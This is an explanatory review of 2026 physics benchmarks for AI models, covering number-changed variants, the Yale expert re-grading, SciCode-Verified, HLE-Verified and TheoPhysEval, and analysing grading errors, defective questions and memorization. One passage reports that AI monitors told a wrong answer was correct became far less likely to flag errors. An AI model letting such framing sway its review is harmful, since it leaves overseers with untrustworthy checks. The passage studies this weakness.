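The paper describes no separate check of the variants, and changing a problem's numbers can make its original formula invalid. Suppose a block is released from rest on a 30° slope with a friction coefficient of 0.3. It slides down with acceleration g(sin θ − 0.3 cos θ), or about 2.4 m/s². At 15°, friction holds the block in place, but the same formula gives −0.3 m/s², an uphill acceleration. A program that only substitutes numbers would therefore produce a wrong reference solution. *EngTrace* avoids this in engineering problems by redrawing values until the scenario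 is physically valid and by letting the values change which equation applies.

On average, the 15 tested models scored 22.5 percentage points lower on the changed problems. Zhang, Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on memory. The comparison seems to use the same problems before and after the change, because the paper lists a "static" score beside the "dynamic" score for the set of 100, though it never defines "static".

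The two scores are calculated differently, however, because a model gets credit for a changed problem only if it solves *every* variant. A model with an independent 80% chance on each of three variants would solve all three 51% of the time (0.8³), a fall of 29 points without any memorization. OpenAI's o3 fell by a similar amount, from 79% to 51%.

| Model | Original | All three variants | Predicted without memory, if independent | Possible average per variant |
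|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79% | 51% | 49% | 51–84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 55% | 46% | 55–85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% | 51% | 34% | 51–84% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 39% | 21% | 39–80% |

All 15 models solved every variant of a problem more often than they would if their chances on each variant were independent. This doesn't rule out memory, because, as with PHYRD's multi-part problems, a mix of easy and hard problems also raises that rate. Suppose a model always solves 45 of the 100 problems, never solves 5, and has a 60% chance on each attempt at the other 50. It will average 75% on any version, but solve all three variants of only about 56% of the problems. The actual scores of o1 and o3-mini were 75% and 55%.

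The last column of the table shows how little we can conclude from the published scores. A problem counts as solved only if the model solves all three variants, so a model that fails a problem may still have solved two of them. o3 fully solved 51% of problems, so its average per variant could be anywhere from 51% to 84%. Its original score of 79% falls within that range, and the original score of every other model tested also falls within that model's range. The results are compatible with heavy reliance on memory, but also with no loss of accuracy when the numbers change.

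The all-variants rule is still useful for measuring reliability. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) uses an earlier version that also requires a correct answer to the original problem. Under that version, with three variants, the model with an independent 80% chance of solving each problem scores 41%. Adding more variants would widen the gap between its 80% accuracy and this score, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how much a model has memorized.

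### Average scores also fall

Zhou, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *SciDA*, avoided this problem by averaging accuracy over five random draws of the numbers. Their benchmark has about 1,000 problems in physics, mathematics, chemistry and biology, with a short program to calculate each answer. On the physics problems, every model still did worse with random numbers:

| Model, mid-2025 | Original numbers | Random numbers |
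|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 37% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 40% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no code interpreter | 38% | 22% |

This is better evidence that something about the original numbers helps the models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that contamination is widespread, but easier arithmetic could also explain much of the difference. People who write exam problems often choose numbers that cancel or have simple square roots, and randomly drawn numbers rarely do. The team inspected wrong answers from two models and found that at least two-thirds of the errors outside biology were calculation errors, a category that included errors in units and precision.

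A code interpreter reduced the gap. Across all four subjects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 46% to 27% without one and from 50% to 38% with one when the numbers were changed. The remaining 12-point drop could come from memorization or from random values that make a problem invalid. The team checked that its programs ran and gave valid results on five draws, which wouldn't catch every case like the block that doesn't move.

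Larger numbers also distorted results on GSM-Symbolic, a well-known mathematics test that changes the names and numbers in school word problems. GSM-Symbolic reported that models did worse on the changed versions, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-tested 20 models and found a statistically significant effect for only eight. The changed versions tended to contain larger integers, which partly or fully explained the decline for several models. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns.

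### What a fair comparison requires

The simplest way to fix ABench-Physics would be to publish each model's average accuracy on the variants next to its accuracy on the originals. Alternatively, testers could run each original three times and require three correct answers, so that originals and variants are scored by the same rule. Each original also needs the same wording as its variants, and someone has to solve the variants, or at least check that the same equations still apply.

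The arithmetic should also be equally hard in both versions. Testers can choose new numbers that work out as neatly as the old ones, or give models a code interpreter for both versions. Generating equivalent variants automatically is still a major challenge, according to *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI* (2026). That paper also cites evidence that adding irrelevant details to a standard problem can lower models' scores considerably, even when the solution stays the same.

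As with PHYRD, it would also help to count wrong answers that match the original solution. If a ramp's height is changed from 5 m to 8 m and a model still gives the original answer of 9.9 m/s, a calculation slip is unlikely to be the cause.

A fair test also needs more than 100 problems. For the model with 50 uncertain problems described above, comparing one attempt at each original with the average of three variants would measure the difference only to within about eight points either way. Using ten variants of each problem would only reduce that margin to about seven points, because most of it comes from the single attempt at each original. Also making repeated attempts at the originals would reduce it further.

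Even a model that passes a fair test may rely on memorised physics. Zhang argues that changing numbers can't show whether a model does physics, because the standard results appear repeatedly in its training data. In the ramp problem, a model that remembers v = √(2gh) can get every variant right without deriving the formula. Changing the physical conditions, as PHYRD does, makes it harder to succeed from memory.

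## The 2026 expert re-grading of six physics benchmarks

A model can score too high because it has memorised answers, or too low because the problems or graders are faulty. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, had physicists examine why models lost points on six benchmarks. The team concluded that most of the lost points were due to the benchmarks and their graders, and that leading models solve well-posed physics problems far more reliably than published scores suggest.

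### Who reviewed what

The audit covered text-only questions with a definite final answer. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics (a large set of undergraduate problems) draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote the questions for the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory (the physics of solids and other systems of many interacting particles).

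On PHYBench, PRISM-Physics, UGPhysics and Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model had one attempt at each question in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, and up to five in the other two. Physics PhD students labelled each failure as a model error, a grader error or a benchmark error. They could see the reference solution, the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review. The team excluded every question with a defective statement or reference solution.

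For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, specialists reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, with one reviewer per question. They repaired defects where they could and excluded only three questions.

| Benchmark | Questions tested | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 failed | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 failed | 26 | 48 | 0 |
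| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 failed | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 failed | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | all 50 | 30 | not available | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | not available | 5 |
| Total | | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Benchmark errors make up 63% of the 308 cases, grader errors 31% and model errors 6%. The 19 model errors are a minimum, because a case with a defective question was labelled a benchmark error even if the model also made a mistake. A question counted as defective if it omitted an assumption that solvers needed and could not infer from the problem.

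### Right answers marked wrong

Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, whose graders are programs. In PHYBench's rope-tension problem, for example, the program gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answer, P/(3√6), a score of zero, although it equals the reference solution, √6P/18.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the program uses SymPy to put both formulas into a standard form before comparing their trees. SymPy automatically moves a square root out of a denominator, so the two trees should have been identical and the score 100. The program therefore probably failed earlier, for example when converting one of the formulas from LaTeX, the markup language models use to write mathematics.

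The program's mistakes also distorted comparisons between models. On the same 100 PHYBench problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After the team changed the grader and removed 13 defective problems, all three scored between 88% and 90%. Gemini's original 20-point lead over GPT may have arisen because the program misgraded GPT's answers more often due to the way GPT writes them.

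PRISM-Physics had even more grader errors. In one problem, about an Olympic diver slowing down in water, the grading program gave the model's answer a score of zero even though it matched the reference solution on the entry speed (14 m/s), the depth at which the diver has lost 90% of that speed (5.76 m) and all the formulas. One of the few differences was that the model wrote bx/m where the reference has (b/m)x.

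Ansari and colleagues used an AI judge for the corrected scores on all six benchmarks. An AI judge can recognise equivalent formulas, but it can also accept wrong answers. On four of the benchmarks, reviewers saw only answers that had been marked wrong, so they could not have found wrong answers that a grader had accepted.

### Questions with wrong or missing information

Some reference solutions are wrong. In one question from Humanity's Last Exam, two observers see the same four stars. The first sees every pair of stars separated by the same angle. The second sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle the second observer sees between stars i and j.

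In special relativity, if the products (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) and (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) are equal for one observer, they are equal for every observer. They are equal for the observer who sees equal angles, so the requested ratio is (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃) = 1/(1 + 1/√2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer. The reference solution has the right algebra but a mistake in the final arithmetic.

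Other questions leave out a convention. CritPt's challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a grid of quantum spins in which each spin interacts with three neighbours. The solver has to find how many ground states a small grid has, how many of them are in a certain class, and their energy to three decimal places. The problem sets the strength of each interaction to 1 but doesn't give the formula for the energy.

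Physicists describe spins with either Pauli matrices, σ, or spin operators, S = σ/2. An interaction between two spins is a product of two of these, so SS is a quarter of σσ. For a single pair of spins, the lowest energy is −1 with Pauli matrices and −1/4 with spin operators. Every interaction in the grid scales the same way, so the grid's energies also differ by a factor of four.

Multiplying every energy by the same number doesn't change which states are lowest, so a solver who uses spin operators can still get both ground-state counts right. But they can still fail the whole challenge, because CritPt requires every part to be correct. Both conventions are common, so an expert wouldn't necessarily use Pauli matrices, even though Alexei Kitaev did when he introduced the model. The repair only adds the formula with Pauli matrices.

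*CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) had the highest share of defective questions, 30 out of 50. An international panel of condensed matter theorists wrote the problems, which they would expect a strong graduate student to solve. The authors could test their drafts on GPT-4o and three Gemini models, and used the results to make the problems harder. Once every available model had failed a problem, another author checked the solution. GPT-5 had the best score in 2025, at 30%.

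This is adversarial filtering, which tends to raise the share of faulty questions, although nobody has measured how many of the rejected drafts were faulty. The high share also shows that one other expert's check is not enough for such problems.

One of the defective questions asks which of four statements are true of a quantum Ising model, a system of spins that tend to align with their neighbours. Statement (c) is that, in a certain magnetic field, the correlation between two spins falls exponentially to zero with distance. The reference solution marks this as true, but the field gives each spin a nonzero average, m, so the ordinary correlation between distant spins approaches m², not zero. Only the *connected* correlation, which subtracts m², falls to zero. The repair specifies the connected correlation in (c), settles the conditions for two other statements and changes the reference solution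 from "a; c" to "a; b; c".

### How much of the rise comes from dropping questions

Some corrected scores leave out questions that counted in the original ones, so a score can rise simply because the team removed questions the model had failed. The table gives GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy before and after the audit. The fourth column is the highest score that exclusion alone could have produced, assuming the model got every excluded question wrong in the original test.

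| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Maximum from exclusion alone | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 30% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 18% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 82% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 62% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 42% | 87.5% |

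On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, excluding questions accounts for only a few points of the rise in scores, and most of it comes from better grading. CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison of the six because the team used the same AI judge before and after and excluded only one question, so the rise must come almost entirely from the repairs.

Exclusion can account for the entire rise on Humanity's Last Exam. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers fell slightly, from 382 to 365, while its attempts fell by 43%, from 808 to 464.

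The corrected score can still be right, since defective questions should not count, but it depends heavily on whether the reviewers labelled the 86 excluded questions correctly. Two reviewers labelled 84 of the 98 failed questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of these, one reviewer blamed the model and the other blamed the benchmark. A third reviewer then decided. If 13 of the excluded questions were sound, and the model always failed them, its corrected score would be 71% instead of 79%.

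On the four benchmarks that PhD students reviewed, pairs of reviewers chose different labels for 56 of 196 questions. In 34 of those cases, both blamed something other than the model, so they agreed on whether the model was at fault 89% of the time. However, both reviewers had seen the model's response and an AI-written review, which could have led them to the same mistake. Asking some reviewers to solve the questions without this material would have tested for that.

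Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores use different questions, but reply that the model often gave a correct solution when the reference was wrong, so the excluded questions are not just ones it can't do. This is a good answer for questions like the one about the four stars, but the paper doesn't say how many of the 86 were like that. Repairing the questions, as the team did for CMT-Benchmark, would have shown whether the model could solve them.

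### Errors that the audit could not see

Reviewers also never checked the 252 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol passed on those four benchmarks, so any wrong reference solutions that it matched are still there. CMT-Benchmark, where experts reviewed every question, suggests that many passed questions are defective too. Before the repairs, the model failed 14 of the benchmark's 50 questions in all four attempts. Since 30 questions were defective, it must have passed at least 16 defective ones at least once.

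Finding these defects would probably not change the corrected scores much. Suppose that 20 of the questions the model passed on Humanity's Last Exam are also defective, and that it gets them right 85% of the time. Removing them would lower its score from 79% to about 77%. But defective questions could help detect contamination, because a model that repeatedly gives a wrong published answer may have seen it in training, especially if the mistake is not one a solver would naturally make.

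### Why CritPt's score rose so much

Scores rose more on CritPt than on the other two expert-written benchmarks, and the repairs explain little of the rise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed challenges before the team repaired any of them. The choice of challenges doesn't explain the rise either, because the model would have scored only 40% on those 56 even if all its correct answers in the original test had come from them.

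Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, of which there were at least three. GPT-5.6 Sol had tools in the audit but not in the original test. An AI judge replaced the official grading program, which can require 12 correct digits. The reviewers also wrote their own reference solutions because the official ones are private.

Tools cannot fully explain the higher scores, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in either test and rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. That leaves the grading and the reference solutions. The flaw would be in CritPt if its official grading program rejects correct answers, but in the audit if the reviewers' solutions contain mistakes.

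According to the appendix, reviewers solved the challenges themselves before comparing the model's responses with their solutions. This order should prevent a reviewer from being persuaded by a plausible answer. However, reviewers could also use AI tools if they verified the results, and only one reviewer worked on each challenge. A reviewer who used GPT-5.6 Sol, or a model that makes similar mistakes, could have written a reference solution with the same error as the answer under review.

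Before the repairs, the model's accuracy was 82.6%, or 185 correct answers out of 224. The 35 sound challenges can account for at most 140 of these, so at least 45 of the 84 attempts on the 21 defective challenges matched the reviewers' solutions. The model may have made the same conventional choices as the reviewers where a problem was unclear. If so, the missing information was often not much of an obstacle.

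The auditors could check their solutions without seeing the official ones by submitting their answers for the 35 sound challenges to CritPt's grading server and leaving the other 35 blank. A score near 50% would mean that the official solutions agree with theirs, and that strict grading or the model's formatting caused most of the gap. A much lower score would mean that either many of the auditors' solutions or many of the official ones are wrong.

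Zhu, Tian and colleagues last revised *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) in May 2026, four months before the audit. The nearest thing to a response from the CritPt team is the corrected dataset, CritPt v2. Humanity's Last Exam also has a refined version, the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis uses in its overall index.

Anthropic had separately found many of the same kinds of flaw in CritPt. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that experts corrected 31 of the 71 problem statements (44%) for ambiguity, missing information or typos. The Yale reviewers found a similar share of challenges, 38%, defective. On the full benchmark, with the 31 corrected statements, Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% over 16 attempts at each problem.

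This supports the view that current models can solve most of CritPt, but the evidence is not fully independent because Anthropic tested its own model, used another of its models as the judge and doesn't say who wrote the reference solutions.

### Corrections to other benchmarks

The strongest evidence that defects can lower scores comes from an audit of SciCode, a set of research problems in physics, mathematics and other sciences that a model solves by writing code. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had specialists check all 65 test problems, including those that models had passed. They found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the tests to reject correct solutions. They repaired every problem but one.

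The team then tested twelve models on the same 64 problems before and after the corrections, using the same software. Accuracy on subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, with GPT-5.6 Sol rising from 58.2% to 98.3%. Removing failed questions cannot explain this rise, so the test avoids the main weakness of the re-scoring of Humanity's Last Exam.

Hu and colleagues also looked for defects in SciCode that raise models' scores, but found only eight tests that were too lenient, which they made stricter. SciCode's defects therefore mostly lowered scores, and the same may be true of other benchmarks that compare a precise result with a single reference.

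The most common scientific defect was an unstated convention, with 77 cases, compared with 33 wrong reference answers. For example, one problem requires splitting a matrix into two factors, Q and R. Flipping the signs of Q's final column and R's bottom-right entry doesn't change their product, but the test accepted only one choice of sign, which the problem didn't specify. The Kitaev problem had a similar missing convention. Of the defects that caused correct solutions to be rejected, 78% took specialist knowledge to spot.

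*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, accepting 668 without changes, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Model scores rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose statement or answer it corrected, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. Over the full set, scores rose by about 7 to 12 points.

In physics, the reviewers for Zhai and colleagues were much less certain than Yale's. Among the physics questions that failed their first check, they confirmed only 30% of the problem statements as sound and marked most of the rest as uncertain, not wrong. The Yale reviewers had no "uncertain" label. They could skip questions outside their expertise, but otherwise had to attribute each failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark. Some of the 86 benchmark errors Yale reported may therefore be questions that Zhai and colleagues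 would have left undecided.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whether or not models had failed them, and found that 16 had wrong or unphysical reference answers. Of the 90 questions used in their main study, they corrected the answers to 14 and dropped another 11 for reasons such as ill-posed statements or more than one defensible answer. In total, 25 of the 90 questions (28%) were defective.

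The Yale team found a higher defect rate, 43%, even though it checked only failed questions. Part of the difference may come from the choice of questions, because Yeadon and colleagues had already removed multiple-choice and factual-recall questions. But if the true rate were 28%, about 29 of Yale's 86 exclusions would be mistaken. GPT-5.6 Sol's corrected score would then drop to 63%, assuming it always failed those 29.

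The models' scores are somewhat reassuring. With the corrected answers, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 65% on Yeadon and colleagues' questions. Gemini's corrected score in the Yale audit was also 65%, though the two sets of questions only partly overlap.

Yeadon and colleagues also found an error that raises the models' scores. Of 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. The Yale team's six corrected scores depend only on final answers, so they give full credit to solutions like these.

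In their main experiment, the researchers told seven AI monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, which made the monitors 66 percentage points less likely to report an error in the solution. The AI-written reviews in the Yale audit could have a similar weakness if the model that wrote them relied on a wrong reference solution.

### What the models still got wrong

After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 questions: 19 from Humanity's Last Exam, six each from PHYBench, UGPhysics and CritPt, five from CMT-Benchmark and three from PRISM-Physics. Ansari and colleagues describe three common reasons for these failures.

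The model sometimes answered a slightly different question. One problem in quantum field theory asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but it reported the sum of their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. Physicists usually need the reciprocals, because they divide each diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor, so the model may have defaulted to them.

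It also missed special cases that the problem allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question includes the possibility that electrons cannot hop between sites. Electrons can still form pairs in that case, but pairing alone is not enough to make the material a superconductor. The model overlooked this case in all four attempts and accepted the claim that the material is superconducting.

In other questions, the model used a correct result where the conditions for it did not hold. In one problem, a projectile explodes in mid-air. The fragments' centre of mass continues along the original path only until the first fragment lands. The fragments can land at different times, so their landing points do not show where the centre of mass was at any one moment, but the model combined them as if they did. In another problem, three of the model's four attempts included an extra minus sign from a paper about a related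 quantity.

Hu and colleagues saw a similar error in SciCode. One problem gives a non-standard version of an equation, and without the expert-written background as a reminder, all three models in that comparison replaced it with the textbook version. Like the misplaced minus sign, this error seems to come from a model relying on something it had read instead of the problem it was given, although a reader with the source paper open could make the same mistake.

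Only the strongest models come close to saturating the corrected benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model tested without tools, scored 55% on the corrected CMT-Benchmark, 39% on Humanity's Last Exam and 28% on CritPt. High scores are also weak evidence that a model can do research. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents did not fully solve any of them.

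Some of the 45 remaining failures may themselves be benchmark errors. Reviewers had checked only 12 of the 116 questions left from Humanity's Last Exam, so at least seven of the 19 that GPT-5.6 Sol still missed have reference solutions that no reviewer has checked.

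## TheoPhysEval: unpublished calculations attempted with and without the literature

The Yale audit suggested that leading models can solve most well-posed physics problems. In October 2026, TheoPhysEval tested this on 50 calculations with unpublished answers. Chandra and colleagues gathered them in eleven areas of theoretical physics, from fluid flow to black holes. Five AI agents attempted each calculation twice, once with web search and once without.

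### A day's work for a world expert

Contributors supplied results from their research notes or altered calculations from their own recent papers. The answers had to be easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that contributors had to give up a possible publication or carry out a small research project for the benchmark. The team advised them to publish anything important instead, so the problems extend known results with known techniques.

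To describe difficulty, the team says a typical problem takes a world expert a day or less, but it gives an actual time for only one problem. Suvrat Raju, one of the project's two coordinators, took about a day to adapt a black-hole calculation from a paper he had co-written. The team estimates that other experts would have needed several days, because they would first have had to reconstruct the original calculation, which Raju already had. The longer estimate is the fairer comparison for an AI agent, which also has to start from scratch.

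Expert time also includes tedious work, such as writing and debugging a program, which agents do quickly. If the team published each contributor's time, anyone could check whether more agents fail on the problems that take experts longer.

### The black-string problem from source paper to answer

The problem that took Raju a day concerns a black string (a black hole stretched along an extra direction of space) between two membranes called branes in four-dimensional anti-de Sitter space. Given the angle of the branes and the temperature, 1/(2π), the model must calculate the Page time, when the entropy of the black hole's radiation stops growing.

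In this kind of theory, entropy is proportional to the area of a minimal surface, and here there are two candidates. One surface crosses the horizon and joins the two sides of the black string, and its area grows with time. The other is a pair of surfaces, one on each side, that run from the defect (the line where the branes meet) to a brane, and their area stays constant. The smaller area sets the entropy, so the entropy stops growing when the two areas become equal.

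A solver would probably start from *Information Transfer with a Gravitating Bath* (2021), in which Geng, Karch and colleagues worked out the five-dimensional case. The coordinates are an angle μ and a distance u, which runs from 0 at the defect to u_h at the horizon. In D dimensions, the temperature is (D−2)/(4πu_h), and the area for each unit of the defect is

∫ √(du²/h + u²dμ²) / (u sin μ)^(D−2), where h = 1 − (u/u_h)^(D−2).

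Going from five dimensions to four changes the power from 3 to 2 and moves the horizon. At a temperature of 1/(2π), the four-dimensional formula gives u_h = 1 and the five-dimensional one gives 1.5.

The growing surface starts with an area of 2∫du/(u²√(1−u²)), integrated from a small cutoff ε to 1, or about 2/ε. This diverges as ε goes to zero, but the constant pair has the same divergent part, so only the finite difference in area, ΔA, matters.

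Finding ΔA requires a numerical calculation. Near the defect, the constant surfaces follow μ ≈ π/2 + cu², where c is unknown. The solver guesses c, traces the surface outward and adjusts c until the surface meets the brane at a right angle. The growing surface gains area slowly at first, then at a rate approaching 1 per unit of time, so the Page time is somewhat later than t = ΔA.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved this problem both with and without search. The other three agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, failed both times. With search, Gemini and GLM used the source paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Without search, all three calculated the lengths of curves instead of the areas of surfaces.

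### Why formulas became numbers

The black-string problem already has a numerical answer. For problems that end in a formula, Chandra and colleagues supplied numerical values to substitute into it, because an AI judge could make errors when comparing formulas. Some of the supplied values don't affect the answer.

One problem about particle scattering shows how this works. Its condition, that a certain function vanishes when particles scatter straight backward, leads to two general formulas. To turn them into a number, the prompt supplies all but one coefficient for each:

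- 7 + 8 + 50 − 20c = 0, so c = 3.25
- 5 + 3 + 18 − 27α = 0, so α = 26/27

The agent then reports 108c + 67α, or about 415.52. Nobody is likely to guess that number, and a program can check it easily. A day is only a rough guide to difficulty, since the algebra here takes a few lines once the solver understands the condition. All five agents solved the problem both times.

The conversion can make a prompt inconsistent. A problem about spacetimes near a black hole's horizon defines two labels, k and k̃, that can each be −1, 0 or 1, and then asks for a numerical result with k = 3 and k̃ = 2. These values have no meaning under the problem's definitions, though the general formula still gives an answer. Every agent calculated the result correctly, but it would also have been reasonable to reject the question.

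### Results in both conditions

Each agent attempted each problem once in each condition and could run code in both. The middle columns show the number of problems that an agent solved in only one condition.

| Agent | Solved with search | Solved without search | Only with search | Only without search | Cost per problem, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 3 | 0 | $2.33 |
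| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 2 | 2 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 5 | 2 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 6 | 4 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 6 | 11 | $6.23 at list prices |

These scores are higher than those on most research-level benchmarks, partly because Chandra and colleagues did not reject problems that AI could solve. The results show how much a filter would have mattered. Suppose the team had kept only the 16 problems that Gemini failed with search:

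| Agent, with search | All 50 problems | The 16 that Gemini failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 25% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 19% |

The second column estimates how often an agent succeeds at calculations like these. The third shows how often it succeeds where Gemini fails, which is less useful to a physicist deciding whether to rely on the agent.

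The unfiltered set is a sample of hard calculations with checkable answers that someone was willing to leave unpublished, which is narrower than the team's description of it as representative of problems in theoretical physics. The organisers invited physicists they knew, and some fields produce such calculations more readily than others.

Model performance may also have influenced how hard the problems are. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the problems had to get harder with each new generation of models during the six months or so of collection. If so, the set is harder than a neutral sample, which makes Astra's score more impressive but "representative" a less accurate description of the set.

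### Does the small difference show memorization?

Chandra and colleagues infer from the similar scores with and without the literature that leading models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. They are probably right about the strongest models, but the average scores are weak evidence.

First, the averages are too uncertain to show whether search helped or hurt. Together, the five agents answered correctly in 177 of 250 attempts with search and 174 of 250 without it. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of search would run from about −4 to +6 percentage points. The outcome differed in 41 of the 250 pairs of attempts, but with only one run per condition, it is impossible to tell how many of those outcomes would have changed if the agent had tried again under the same conditions.

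Search helped on some problems and hurt on others, and as on CritPt, these gains and losses can cancel out in the average. Opus solved a problem about particles in swirling fluid without search, but with search it found the relevant paper and used the paper's starting conditions instead of those in the prompt. GLM lost four linked problems with search because of an early sign error, which accounts for most of its lower score in that condition.

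Many of the problems also don't require the literature. Some state every equation and parameter, so the agent only has to calculate. The four linked problems, on the electronic structure of atoms and a crystal, came with a folder of papers in both conditions. Astra solved three problems only with search, but persistence may have mattered more than access to papers. Without search, it used between a twelfth and a sixth as many tokens on these problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible.

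An agent can also derive a formula it hasn't memorized. One problem asks about a "fermion parity pump", and the expected solution uses a construction from a paper posted in May 2026, after the April cutoff that BioStudyBench lists for Astra. Astra solved the problem without search. If that cutoff is right, Astra either learned the construction from earlier work or derived the answer itself.

The best evidence for memorization comes from individual problems. In one, the task is to find the two lowest frequencies of a wave in a spacetime identified only by the number of a 2016 paper and settings such as k = 1, m = 0 and n = 3. A model cannot work out by reasoning how that paper defines k, m and n. Astra and Opus both solved the problem without search, so they must have learned the notation in training, from that paper or from later ones that use it.

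A better test would repeat both conditions several times on problems of this kind.

In this benchmark, a model can remember the source paper without knowing the answer. The paper on the five-dimensional case does not contain the four-dimensional Page time, and the two agents that copied its formulas got the answer wrong. Memorization is therefore much less of a problem here than on a benchmark that asks for published results.

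Leaked answers would be more serious, and the team acknowledges that it cannot rule them out. Some contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems, and those conversations could have ended up in a developer's training data.

### When the experts were wrong

Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes Raju as saying that Astra's score began in the "late eighties" and rose as experts corrected their answers. On 50 problems, a rise from 88% to the final 98% would be five more correct answers, so about five reference solutions changed.

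Kagan-Kans reports that the team gave Astra the human solutions to the problems it seemed to have failed and asked it to find its mistakes. Astra instead pointed to subtle errors in the human solutions, and the experts agreed when they checked. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, admitted that one of the wrong answers was his.

The checking was one-sided, as in much of the Yale audit. Chandra and colleagues report no similar check of the answers that Astra had matched, so corrections could raise its score but never lower it. The experts also saw Astra's argument before revising their solutions, which could have influenced them.

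The bias is probably small here because most of the answers are long decimals or lists of numbers, and two solvers are very unlikely to reach the same wrong one by chance. They would have to make the same mistake, for example by using the same faulty formula from a source paper. An AI-assisted reference solution could also share an error with the agent under test.

On 48 of the 50 problems, both Astra and Opus matched the final reference solution in at least one condition. Because the two models come from different developers, their agreement is good evidence that those solutions are correct, though both models may have learned from the same papers.

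Astra was the only agent to solve one of the remaining two problems, and that problem's prompt was incomplete. The task was to derive a series for π from a physics formula, but the prompt didn't specify N, the number of subtractions in that formula. After the final runs, the team found this omission and accepted answers for both N = 1 and N = 2, the values the agents had chosen. A person would need to check an answer that used N = 3. A second prompt, about wormholes, left out several conventions, and the team again accepted the agents' choices. This is fair to the tested agents, but the automatic grader may reject a correct answer from a future agent that makes a different choice.

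No agent solved the last problem, which was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. The reference solution includes fractional derivatives and a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. Most physicists would not expect either in a "differential equation", and the team concedes that the problem might seem unfair. The team kept it because researchers sometimes have to relax their assumptions to explain data. Any equation that fitted the curve would have earned credit. In a separate chat, Astra guessed that the equation needed both features but didn't find the right parameters.

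### What a near-perfect score leaves open

The benchmark can no longer show whether a new model is better than Astra at this kind of calculation. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version, because contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could.

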